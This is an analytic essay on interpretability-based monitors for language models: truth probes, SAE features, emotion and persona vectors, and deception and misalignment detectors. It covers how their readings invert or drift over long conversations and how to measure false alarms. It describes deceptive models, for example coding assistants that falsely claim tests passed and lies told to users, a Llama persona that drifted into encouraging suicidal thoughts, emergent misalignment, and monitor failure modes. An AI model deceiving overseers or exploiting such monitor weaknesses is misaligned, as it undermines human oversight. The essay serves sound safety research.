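|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
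| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not applicable | 0% |

So the direction stopped tracking the truth and tracked the model's answers instead. This is an especially serious failure for a truth monitor, because the reading would have marked the claims about chakras as true just when Gemma started making them.

The consciousness questions are a weaker test than the chakra questions, because nobody can check the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Both sets may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 22 consciousness questions and 9 chakra questions. The stability on generic questions is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled such questions after these same conversations. The inversion doesn't depend on that choice, because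 it appeared at most layers where the probe worked.

Several variations help to show what causes the change:

- When Gemma took part in a similar conversation about consciousness and wrote its own replies, the readings inverted in much the same way.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations.
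- The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker form of the inversion, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

In another test, the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which a user asks for a review and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions partly recovered but did not become positive. The margin on generic questions fell even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a reading can get worse without any visible change in the answers.

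Steering was also unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, where it could still affect the answer. With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more inclined to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma more inclined to answer "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. A feature's causal effect can change during post-training, and this experiment suggests that a direction's effect can also change within one conversation, even though the model's weights stay the same.

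The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, as the researchers acknowledge, and mostly from one family of models. They reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B but could not use that model for the longer conversations, because it initially answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly. That baseline was too unreliable to measure a decline from.

### Do SAE features change meaning too?

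All of these experiments used probes, not SAE features. Lampinen and colleagues argue that their conclusion extends to SAEs, because people who interpret features usually assume that each one keeps its meaning throughout a text, and the probe results give reason to doubt this. *Priors in Time* raises a related objection to SAEs that treat each token independently.

The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. An SAE feature's raw score, like a probe's, measures the activation along a fixed direction, but the two are trained differently. A probe trained on factual questions will use whatever separates the answers in those questions. An SAE learns its features from millions of tokens of varied text. This could make them more stable, or the SAE could learn separate features for the model's different roles.

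No published study seems to test directly whether SAE features keep their meaning over a conversation. Such a test would be fairly easy with Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could find features that separate right from wrong answers when there is no earlier conversation, then replay the chakra conversation and compute the margin again. They should use the features' raw scores, because a feature that is zero for both answers has a margin of zero whatever its direction represents.

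The closest evidence is about whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) removed each feature in many contexts where it was active and compared how the next-token scores changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, more often had a structured set of effects, while those tied to operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse ones.

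This is a good reason not to assume that a steering result from turn 2 will hold in turn 12. It is weaker evidence that features change their meaning, because a feature for Paris could represent Paris in every context and still promote "Eiffel" in one sentence and "flights" in another.

### Role-play and its rivals

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, meaning that Gemma's representations adjust to the character it is playing, without anything as deep as a change of belief. This fits the argument between two copies, where the readings changed with every speaker, and the weak effect of the stories, where the assistant is the author, not a character. If they are right, a high "factuality" reading might mean only that the current character would agree with the statement.

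However, other experiments suggest that a model can play a role with little change in its truth readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They applied a truth probe to false claims that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. A system prompt made Llama identify as the character every time, but it changed the probe's readings very little.

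On a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, training Llama on answers given in character raised the reading for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment raised the reading for false claims about historical atrocities and the people behind them by 0.28.

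The models' behaviour showed a similar difference. Sturgeon and colleagues presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then asked the model whether it was sure. The models trained on in-character answers defended the false claims 14% of the time, while the misaligned Llama did so 56% of the time.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues placed most of their statements in the user's turn, so the probe may have measured how Llama evaluates someone else's claims. Lampinen and colleagues measured answers given by the assistant. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn, so this can't explain the whole conflict. Differences in the models, the probes or the length of the conversations could also contribute.

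The probes deserve particular suspicion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) argues that many truth probes track something that usually accompanies the truth. It considers three candidates: how likely the model is to give the answer, whether the current persona believes it, and whether the answer follows instructions. By the end of the chakra conversation, a probe tracking either of the first two would favour the false answers, and one tracking the third might too.

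To test for the third, they asked models simple questions and set a rule for the format of the answer. If the question is "What is 7 + 6?" and the answer must be in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answers above the right ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on plain statements of fact and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. They tested it on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they put a true and a false answer after the same character prompt, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the prompt.

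The new probe ranked a true answer above a false one 97.6% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, and at least 90% of the time on all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, whose readings had inverted in the DeepMind experiments. An earlier probe, which reads the activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", scored only 32.8% on Llama.

This suggests that Gemma can play a character and still represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can read. The inverted direction may have been the wrong one to track. But Lampinen and colleagues had also trained on questions where the instructions called for a false answer, and their probe still inverted, so such examples alone can't explain why the newer probe works.

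Two other differences could matter. The newer probe reads the token that ends the assistant's turn, while the DeepMind probe reads the word "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, and the model may adopt a character more fully over many turns. The next experiment would be to run their probe on the chakra conversation. If it still ranked true answers above false ones, the inversion would be mainly a fault of the earlier probe. If it inverted too, long conversations would be a problem for even the best probe now available.

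An SAE feature labelled "false statements" could fail in the same way if the false statements in the texts used to label it were also unlikely or broke a rule.

### Whether there is a lasting state to trace

Even if a feature's meaning stays fixed, tracking a "distress" feature across a conversation can mislead if the model doesn't keep distress active between the moments when it matters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for lasting emotional states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 171 emotion vectors rather than SAE features. These were the kind of story-based contrast vector that Anthropic also used to steer Mythos Preview.

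They found that the vectors are mostly local. Each one tracks the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, and does not keep a record of how anyone feels. For example, a text might describe one friend as calm and another as anxious, and later refer to the calm friend as "her". The "calm" vector becomes active again at "her", where that information is relevant again. A trace of its activity would rise, fall and rise again, even though nothing in the text suggests that the friend's mood changed.

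The same vectors also represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, which is the user on the user's tokens and the assistant on the assistant's. A separate set represents the other speaker's emotion. The model uses both sets for any two characters in a dialogue, so neither is specific to the assistant. A continuous trace of "desperate" therefore switches between describing the user and describing the assistant each time the speaker changes. Plotting the user's and the assistant's turns as separate lines would avoid this.

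Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a longer-lasting signal. They trained a probe to recognise a speaker's emotion in five kinds of dialogue, including some in which the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of new examples, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% by chance. But it was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

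The model may still have a lasting emotional state despite that failure. It may represent the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also store the information in the keys and values of earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. In that case, the residual stream at the current token would contain no trace of the emotion for most of the conversation. A running average like the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* would fill the gaps in the plot, but the continuity would come from the averaging.

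Some context does carry forward. The researchers compared two messages in which a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the same anniversary party. In the late layers, a small difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the identical text about the party and became large at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

Readings at that colon also correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply that followed (0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The test used only eight prompts, but it suggests taking one reading per turn at this fixed position, which at least keeps the surrounding words the same.

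### Drift away from the assistant

The character a model is playing is broader than an emotion and might last longer. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activation when it answered as itself and when it played other roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high reading means the model's activations resemble those of its usual assistant character.

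They then had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each kind of subject, each up to 15 turns long. The readings stayed in the assistant's usual range when the subject was coding or writing. They fell much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted away from its usual assistant persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

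The axis also affects behaviour. Whenever the reading fell below a set minimum, Lu and colleagues added just enough of the direction to bring it back to that minimum. On prompts designed to push the model into playing a harmful character, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

The evidence is mixed on whether "drift" is a state that builds up. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the reading on the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the reading had changed since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before.

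This is plausible, but the two figures don't establish it. If each message set the position afresh, the change between two replies would depend on both the earlier message and the latest one, so the latest message alone would predict the change poorly. The same low figure could also arise if the model had some momentum. In a real conversation, the user's latest message also depends on what came before. A better test would be to send the same message after two different conversations. If the readings matched, there would be little sign of a lasting state.

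In a further experiment, the model's position in the first turn predicted how often it gave harmful replies in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This may not mean that the position persisted, because each first turn began with a prompt assigning a role, and the model could have read that prompt again in the second turn. Position also doesn't fully predict behaviour. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

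### Recalibrating with control questions

A researcher can check whether a reading keeps its meaning by asking the model questions with known answers as the conversation goes on. These questions must stay out of the conversation history, or they would change what they are meant to measure. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise a judgement about a social dispute as the facts emerge, shows how to do this. At each turn, it asks the same multiple-choice question "read-only", without adding it to the history.

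The same approach can be adapted to feature readings:

1. Before the conversation starts, write pairs of replies that differ in the property of interest. For factuality, these are right and wrong answers to the same question. For deception, they might be a false and a true report of the same test. Include pairs on general subjects and pairs on the likely topic of the conversation.
2. After each turn, make a copy of the conversation for every reply in the set, add the question and the reply, record the feature's raw score at a fixed token, and discard the copy.
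3. Compute the margin separately for the general and the topical pairs.
4. Where the margin is clearly positive, rescale the readings from the real conversation so that 0 is the average for the replies without the property and 1 the average for those with it.
5. Where the margin is near zero or negative, mark the readings from that turn as uninterpretable.

Suppose replies with the property average 3 at turn 1 and those without it average −2. A reading of 1 from the real conversation becomes (1 + 2) / 5 = 0.6. By turn 8 the two averages have fallen to 1 and −4, so the same reading becomes (1 + 4) / 5 = 1. The raw reading has not changed, but the recalibrated one has risen from slightly above the midpoint to the average for replies with the property.

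Flipping the sign of a negative margin and continuing to use the readings would be a mistake. An inverted reading shows that the direction is tracking something other than the intended concept, and it may not stay inverted for the next question. In the chakra conversation, flipping the sign would have corrected the readings on chakras but made the readings on science wrong.

That conversation also shows why the topical pairs are essential. The general questions kept a wide margin throughout, so a researcher who used only those would have concluded that the probe was working. Topical pairs are hardest to write for the conversations where monitoring matters most, because the correct answers have to be known in advance. We don't know whether a model is conscious, and we would not need the feature if we already knew what a model was hiding.

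Control questions may also shift the model's representations, as Lampinen and colleagues note, for example by changing the role the model is playing. Science questions in the middle of a spiritual conversation might return the model to its ordinary assistant role, making the feature look more reliable than it was before the questions. Writing the questions in the style of the conversation should reduce this problem.

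The amount of computing is manageable, since 20 questions with two replies each at 15 turns make 600 short runs, and the model can reuse its stored keys and values for the conversation so far. Researchers should also check step 4 by keeping some of the pairs out of the rescaling and seeing whether the rescaled readings classify them correctly at each turn.

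## Testing feature readings against behaviour and simpler monitors

Control questions can show whether a reading still separates true answers from false ones when the researcher already knows which are which, but not how often the feature will catch a false report in an ordinary conversation or flag an honest one. Researchers have to measure those rates on conversations where the facts are on record, and check whether a simpler monitor would have done as well.

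### Setting up the test

Suppose a company wants to know whether a "deception" feature detects when a coding assistant claims to have run tests but hasn't. It needs labels that don't depend on the feature, which the server logs can provide. Labels from a language model that reads the transcripts would be worse, because they would cover only the deceptions a reader can spot. If the feature detected a well-hidden lie, that would be counted as a false alarm, and monitors that read the text would look better than they are.

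As when choosing features, the company should hold out whole conversations, and ideally a whole kind of deception too. It should fix the layer, the measure for each turn and the threshold before looking at the test results. A threshold chosen on the test conversations will fit chance details of those conversations and do worse on new ones.

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. But detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad replies at the same false alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores half of the bad replies above every harmless one and scatters the other half randomly among the harmless ones. Detector B scores half of the harmless replies below every bad one and mixes the other half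 randomly among the bad ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the company accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless replies, A catches just over half of the bad ones and B catches 2%.

The feature should also be compared with other monitors. One should be a probe trained on the raw activations from the same conversations, layer and tokens. Another should read only the text, and could be a language model given the transcript and a list of things to look for. If the text monitor does as well as the feature, detection doesn't require access to the model's activations.

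A weaker monitor can still be worth adding if it catches deceptions that the stronger one misses. Suppose the text monitor catches 80 of 100 deceptions and the feature catches 60. If all 60 are among the 80, the feature adds only false alarms. If the text monitor missed 15 of the 60, the two together catch 95.

### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose 100 of 100,000 turns are deceptive, and a monitor flags 1,000 turns, including 90 of the deceptive ones. It has caught 90% of the deceptive turns and flagged only 910 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 0.9%. But only 90 of its 1,000 flags are correct, a precision of 9%. On a balanced test set of 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 harmless turns, the same monitor would flag about 900 deceptive turns and 9 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%.

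A precision of 9% may be good enough for choosing which turns to review. Reviewers would find one deception in every 11 flagged turns, compared with one in every 1,000 turns picked at random. The same precision would be a poor basis for blocking replies automatically, because the monitor would block ten harmless replies for every deceptive one.

To reach 50% precision without losing any detections, the company would have to cut false alarms from 910 to 90, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the company would need to test the monitor on about 3,300 independent harmless turns, even if the monitor raised no false alarms.

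A monitor that checks every turn is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per turn and the turns are independent, it will flag about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per turn.

Turns in a real conversation are correlated because they share a user, a subject and a style. Suppose all the false alarms come from 2% of conversations, in which novelists are writing about spies and the feature fires on half of the turns. The false-alarm rate per turn is still 1%, but the monitor flags only about 2% of harmless conversations, though it flags the same few users repeatedly.

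If errors were independent, acting only on conversations with at least three flags would reduce the share of harmless conversations flagged from 39% to about 1.4%. Because the errors are correlated, this rule would make almost no difference in the novelists' case.

A test can easily miss such a problem. The number of separate conversations it samples matters more than the number of turns. If 1,000 harmless turns come from only 20 conversations, there is a 67% chance that none of those conversations belongs to a novelist, and the company would then measure a false-alarm rate of zero.

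### Detecting harmful intent

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. They can help a probe only by putting that information in a form that is easier to learn from. Some researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would avoid relying on accidental cues in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

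In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not Gemma refused.

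The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted that data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The original SAEs had not been trained on real chat replies, so the researchers trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the activations themselves. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information about intent.

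This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The probe found a useful direction that the SAE missed, but Smith and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn one.

The test measured how well the features match a human definition of what a user wants, not how well they track the model's own state. One reader of the post argued that the SAE might have captured a slightly different concept that the model uses. In that case, a better test would be whether the features predict what the model does next, such as refusing. This objection has some force for someone who wants to understand Gemma, but less for someone who needs to detect harmful requests.

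### Across 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit ordinary probes, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared them with SAE probes on 113 yes/no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes in the training data.

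The comparison imitates a practitioner who can try several methods but can't see the test results. For each task, the practitioner picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a validation set, then runs it on the test set. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. If SAE probes are useful, including them should raise the average test score.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions in which meaningful features ought to help more, cutting the training data to as few as two examples and making one class as rare as 5%, but the SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in either case. In direct comparisons with ordinary logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often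 did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

One of those failures came from a probe that relied on a feature that worked well in English but poorly in French. The feature, for "living room", identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages, so each feature needs its own test.

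The probes in these tests read only the last token of each text, which may seem unfair to SAEs, since a feature trace covers many tokens. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes were still reading one token. The researchers therefore built a probe on raw activations that learns where to look:

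score = Σ_t w_t (v · h_t), with w_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The vector v determines what the probe detects, and q determines how much weight each token gets, so the probe can give most of the weight to the few relevant tokens. When this probe was added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens rather than from the SAE itself.

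*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, but that the improvement disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes the negative result more credible.

The study compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant, but it predates designs meant to carry information across tokens. The slow features that tracked a prompt injection in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* may be an exception, though they would need to be compared with a probe that learns which tokens to use.

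### Deception detectors that tie near chance

SAE probes roughly matched probes on raw activations when *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared them on Gemma-2-27B, but both kinds did badly. Their training data included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the researchers tested them on four different kinds of lie. These are the AUROC scores for simple linear probes:

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, SAE |
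|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half. It reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", for which the researchers had already filled in the answer "No". Its higher scores suggest that the activations and the features both contain information about most of these lies. Transfer from one kind of lie to another failed, and switching to SAE features did not fix it.

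In the last row, both probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. On another model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.14. Reversing such a probe's scores would make it a good detector of that one kind of lie, but people using a monitor don't know in advance which kind of lie the model will tell.

At the default threshold, the probe on raw activations caught 93% of the lies in the first row but only 22% of those in the second. The study doesn't report how many honest replies the probe flagged, so readers can't work out its precision in a deployment where lies are rare.

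### Following a topic through a reply

SAE features do much better at detecting a text's topic. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) introduces TopicScope, a set of small detectors that assign one of seven business topics to every token. One intended use is detecting when a billing assistant drifts into legal advice while it is still writing.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies for them and marked where each topic began and ended. Most replies covered two to four topics. Some announced a change of topic with a phrase such as "On a separate note", and others changed without any signal. Mallagundla and Patel ran these texts through the small open models Gemma 3 1B and 4B and recorded SAE features from ten layers of each. They kept 150 features per layer and trained three kinds of detector on 7,000 of the texts:

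- a recurrent network, which updates a running summary at each token;
- a convolutional network, which looks at the last 379 tokens;
- a small transformer, which can look back at the whole text.

They chose the 150 features in several ways. One was to keep the features with the largest total activation. Another was to keep those whose average activation differed most between topics relative to its spread within a topic. A third let the set change from token to token. They also trained the same detectors on raw activations.

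The detectors were usually very accurate on 1,500 new texts from the same generator. The scores below are for Gemma 3 4B, with SAE features chosen by how much they differ between topics. F1, averaged here over the seven topics, combines the share of a topic's tokens that the detector finds with the share of the detector's labels that are correct.

| Detector | F1, SAE | F1, raw | Parameters, SAE | Parameters, raw |
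|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 2.1 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 3.6 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

The recurrent detector's performance depended heavily on which features were chosen. Its score on Gemma 3 4B fell from 96.4% to 87.4% when Mallagundla and Patel picked the most active ones instead. A list of a model's most active features is therefore not always a good summary, even of its topic.

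The more important test used Gemma's own replies, since a monitor has to work during generation. These replies had no labels for individual tokens, so Mallagundla and Patel measured what share of tokens the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about. With features chosen by topic or separately for each token, the share was 90 to 98%. Random guessing would score about 38%, because the average prompt asked about 2.65 of the seven topics.

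A detector could score well on this measure by copying the topics from the prompt without following the reply, but another experiment suggests that the detectors mostly don't do this. When the researchers deleted one topic from a reply but left it in the prompt, the detectors assigned that topic to only 1 to 4% of the reply's tokens, on average. The transformer seems to use the prompt somewhat, since putting the sections in a different order from the questions lowered its score by up to 5 points. The convolutional detector, whose window mostly excludes the prompt, lost about 1 point.

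The detectors found every requested topic in 95 to 99% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies, but in far fewer of Gemma's. Mallagundla and Patel think this is mostly because Gemma skips topics when a prompt includes several. That is plausible for such small models, but confirming it would require labelling Gemma's replies. Without those labels, the test also can't show whether a detector responds to a change of topic at the right token.

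The detectors had no "none of these" label, so they classified most of the inserted off-topic jokes and small talk as general news. Some were less confident on the inserted text, but one combination was about as confident there as on the rest. A company that wanted to catch drift into subjects outside its list would need to train its detectors for that case.

Detectors using raw activations were as accurate overall as those using SAE features, so the advantage of the SAE was a smaller detector. With a fixed set of features, the detector's input stays at about 1,500 numbers, whereas an input of raw activations grows with the language model. Detectors whose features could change from token to token lost this advantage, because they had 15 to 43 million parameters.

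The reduction in size is also smaller than it appears in the table. The monitor still has to compute the 1,500 features, which takes another 3.8 million parameters for Gemma 3 4B. With those included, the recurrent detector is about 3.5 times smaller than its counterpart, and the other two are only about a quarter to a third smaller than theirs. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary method to compress the raw activations to 1,500 numbers before training the detector. Mallagundla and Patel don't report this test. They also don't report a comparison with a small classifier that reads only the text, which might do well because the topic is visible in the words.

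Following a topic is much easier than detecting intent. A topic usually lasts hundreds of tokens, so a few mistakes don't matter, while a lie may be only three words long. A text generator can also label topics as it writes. "Every test passed" has the same topic whether or not it is true, so even a perfect topic monitor could not tell an honest report from a false one.

Mallagundla and Patel cite an exception to the negative results, a deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten where SAE probes trained on artificial data detected personal information in real traffic better than other probes did. They also report that Goodfire, which worked on that deployment, advises against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. Personal information, like a topic, is usually visible in the text.

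### Drift during fine-tuning

Researchers can also monitor a model's activations for changes during training, such as emergent misalignment. Testing the model's behaviour for this every few steps takes a lot of compute. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect it from the activations alone.

Researchers made contrast vectors for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four open models. At each saved version of a model, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each vector. A statistical model then used these seven numbers to predict how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers. The researchers counted a version as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers to be misaligned. A second judge from another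 company agreed on the final status of all 36 test runs.

This comes close to the kind of test described above, because the researchers fixed the threshold on four datasets and tested on three others. They compared several sets of measurements on 468 saved versions, of which 217 were dangerous:

| Measurements | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait vectors | 1.8% | 2.0% |
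| Total distance moved by the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE features did worse than measuring how far the activation had moved. But this SAE had only 256 features, fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations, and its inputs were averaged activations, so the result doesn't show that a large, modern SAE would fail. The experiment also shows that vectors chosen for the purpose can be very effective without an SAE.

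The 468 versions come from 36 training runs, so they are correlated, like turns in a conversation. Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to account for this, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 49% for the SAE's miss rate. Nearly half of the versions were dangerous, which inflates the precision. If only 1% were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the trait monitor's flags would be correct.

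The monitor rarely gave early warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it first fired before the behaviour crossed the threshold. It first fired at the same saved version in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Error rates measured on ordinary data might not hold if a model or a user were trying to evade the monitor.

### Discovery or detection

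Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. An SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas training a probe requires examples of the target concept. In an exchange about the Google DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, a question not specific to SAEs.

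Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both negative studies from 2025, answered that people need to detect harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also lost confidence because other applications had failed and because SAEs had faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. He agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs involve discovery and generating hypotheses.

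In one detection study, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data for both methods, which probably helped the ordinary probe outperform the feature-based method.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical, as the feature indicated. Another feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

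Yet the researchers could also find both problems with an ordinary probe. For the second, they ran the probe over millions of tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs were still more practical in one way, because their features already had labels and examples that anyone could browse. An SAE can also separate several cues that a single probe would blend together.

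Marks does not think discovery is the main benefit either. He attributed perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovery, and more to controlling what a model relies on when nobody has data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and uses gender as a cue. Someone who can read the feature labels can remove the gender features without collecting examples labelled by gender. However, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Another participant doubted that such data would often be missing, since researchers could create them with the same effort they were willing to put into interpretability.

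Marks considers it a fair test to let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, with a language model making the judgement instead of people. On three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, the model ranked eight features by relevance, and they dropped the least relevant ones. AUROC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses on unfamiliar text, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

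Whether SAE features help people discover faults needs a separate test. Researchers could plant a hidden fault in several models, then give one team the SAE features and another only the transcripts and a good search tool. They could compare how many faults each team finds, how long it takes and how many false leads it follows. Marks mentions that searching by meaning was a strong competitor to SAEs in an exercise of this kind.

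For conversation traces, this suggests using SAE features to explore a sample of transcripts and simpler tools to monitor the rest. If a feature leads reviewers to a new kind of false report, they can write labelled examples of it and train a probe on them. The probe must raise fewer false alarms than the feature, which only has to be right often enough to make reading the transcripts it flags worthwhile.

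### Monitors that write sentences

Anthropic now uses natural language autoencoders on its Claude models. These are also meant for discovery, but instead of listing features, a model called the activation verbaliser describes the activation in sentences. During training, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences. A sentence can specify who is deceiving whom, which a feature labelled "deception" can't. The verbaliser also isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, so it can describe a concept for which an SAE has no feature.

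As with an SAE, training for reconstruction does not ensure that a description is accurate. A description may help to rebuild the activation because it gets the topic right, even if it invents the model's intention. Training barely penalises a wrong detail that hardly changes the reconstruction. Such errors are also harder to notice in fluent sentences than a badly fitting label is.

A verbaliser can serve as a monitor only with a rule that turns its sentences into a yes or no, such as having another model check them for mentions of deception. The verbaliser and the rule together then need the same test as a feature, including a count of false alarms. Anthropic's check of about 2,700 real coding turns found seven signs of test awareness. If all seven were errors, the false-alarm rate would be 0.26% per turn. If the errors were also independent, about 12% of harmless 50-turn conversations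 would contain at least one false alarm.

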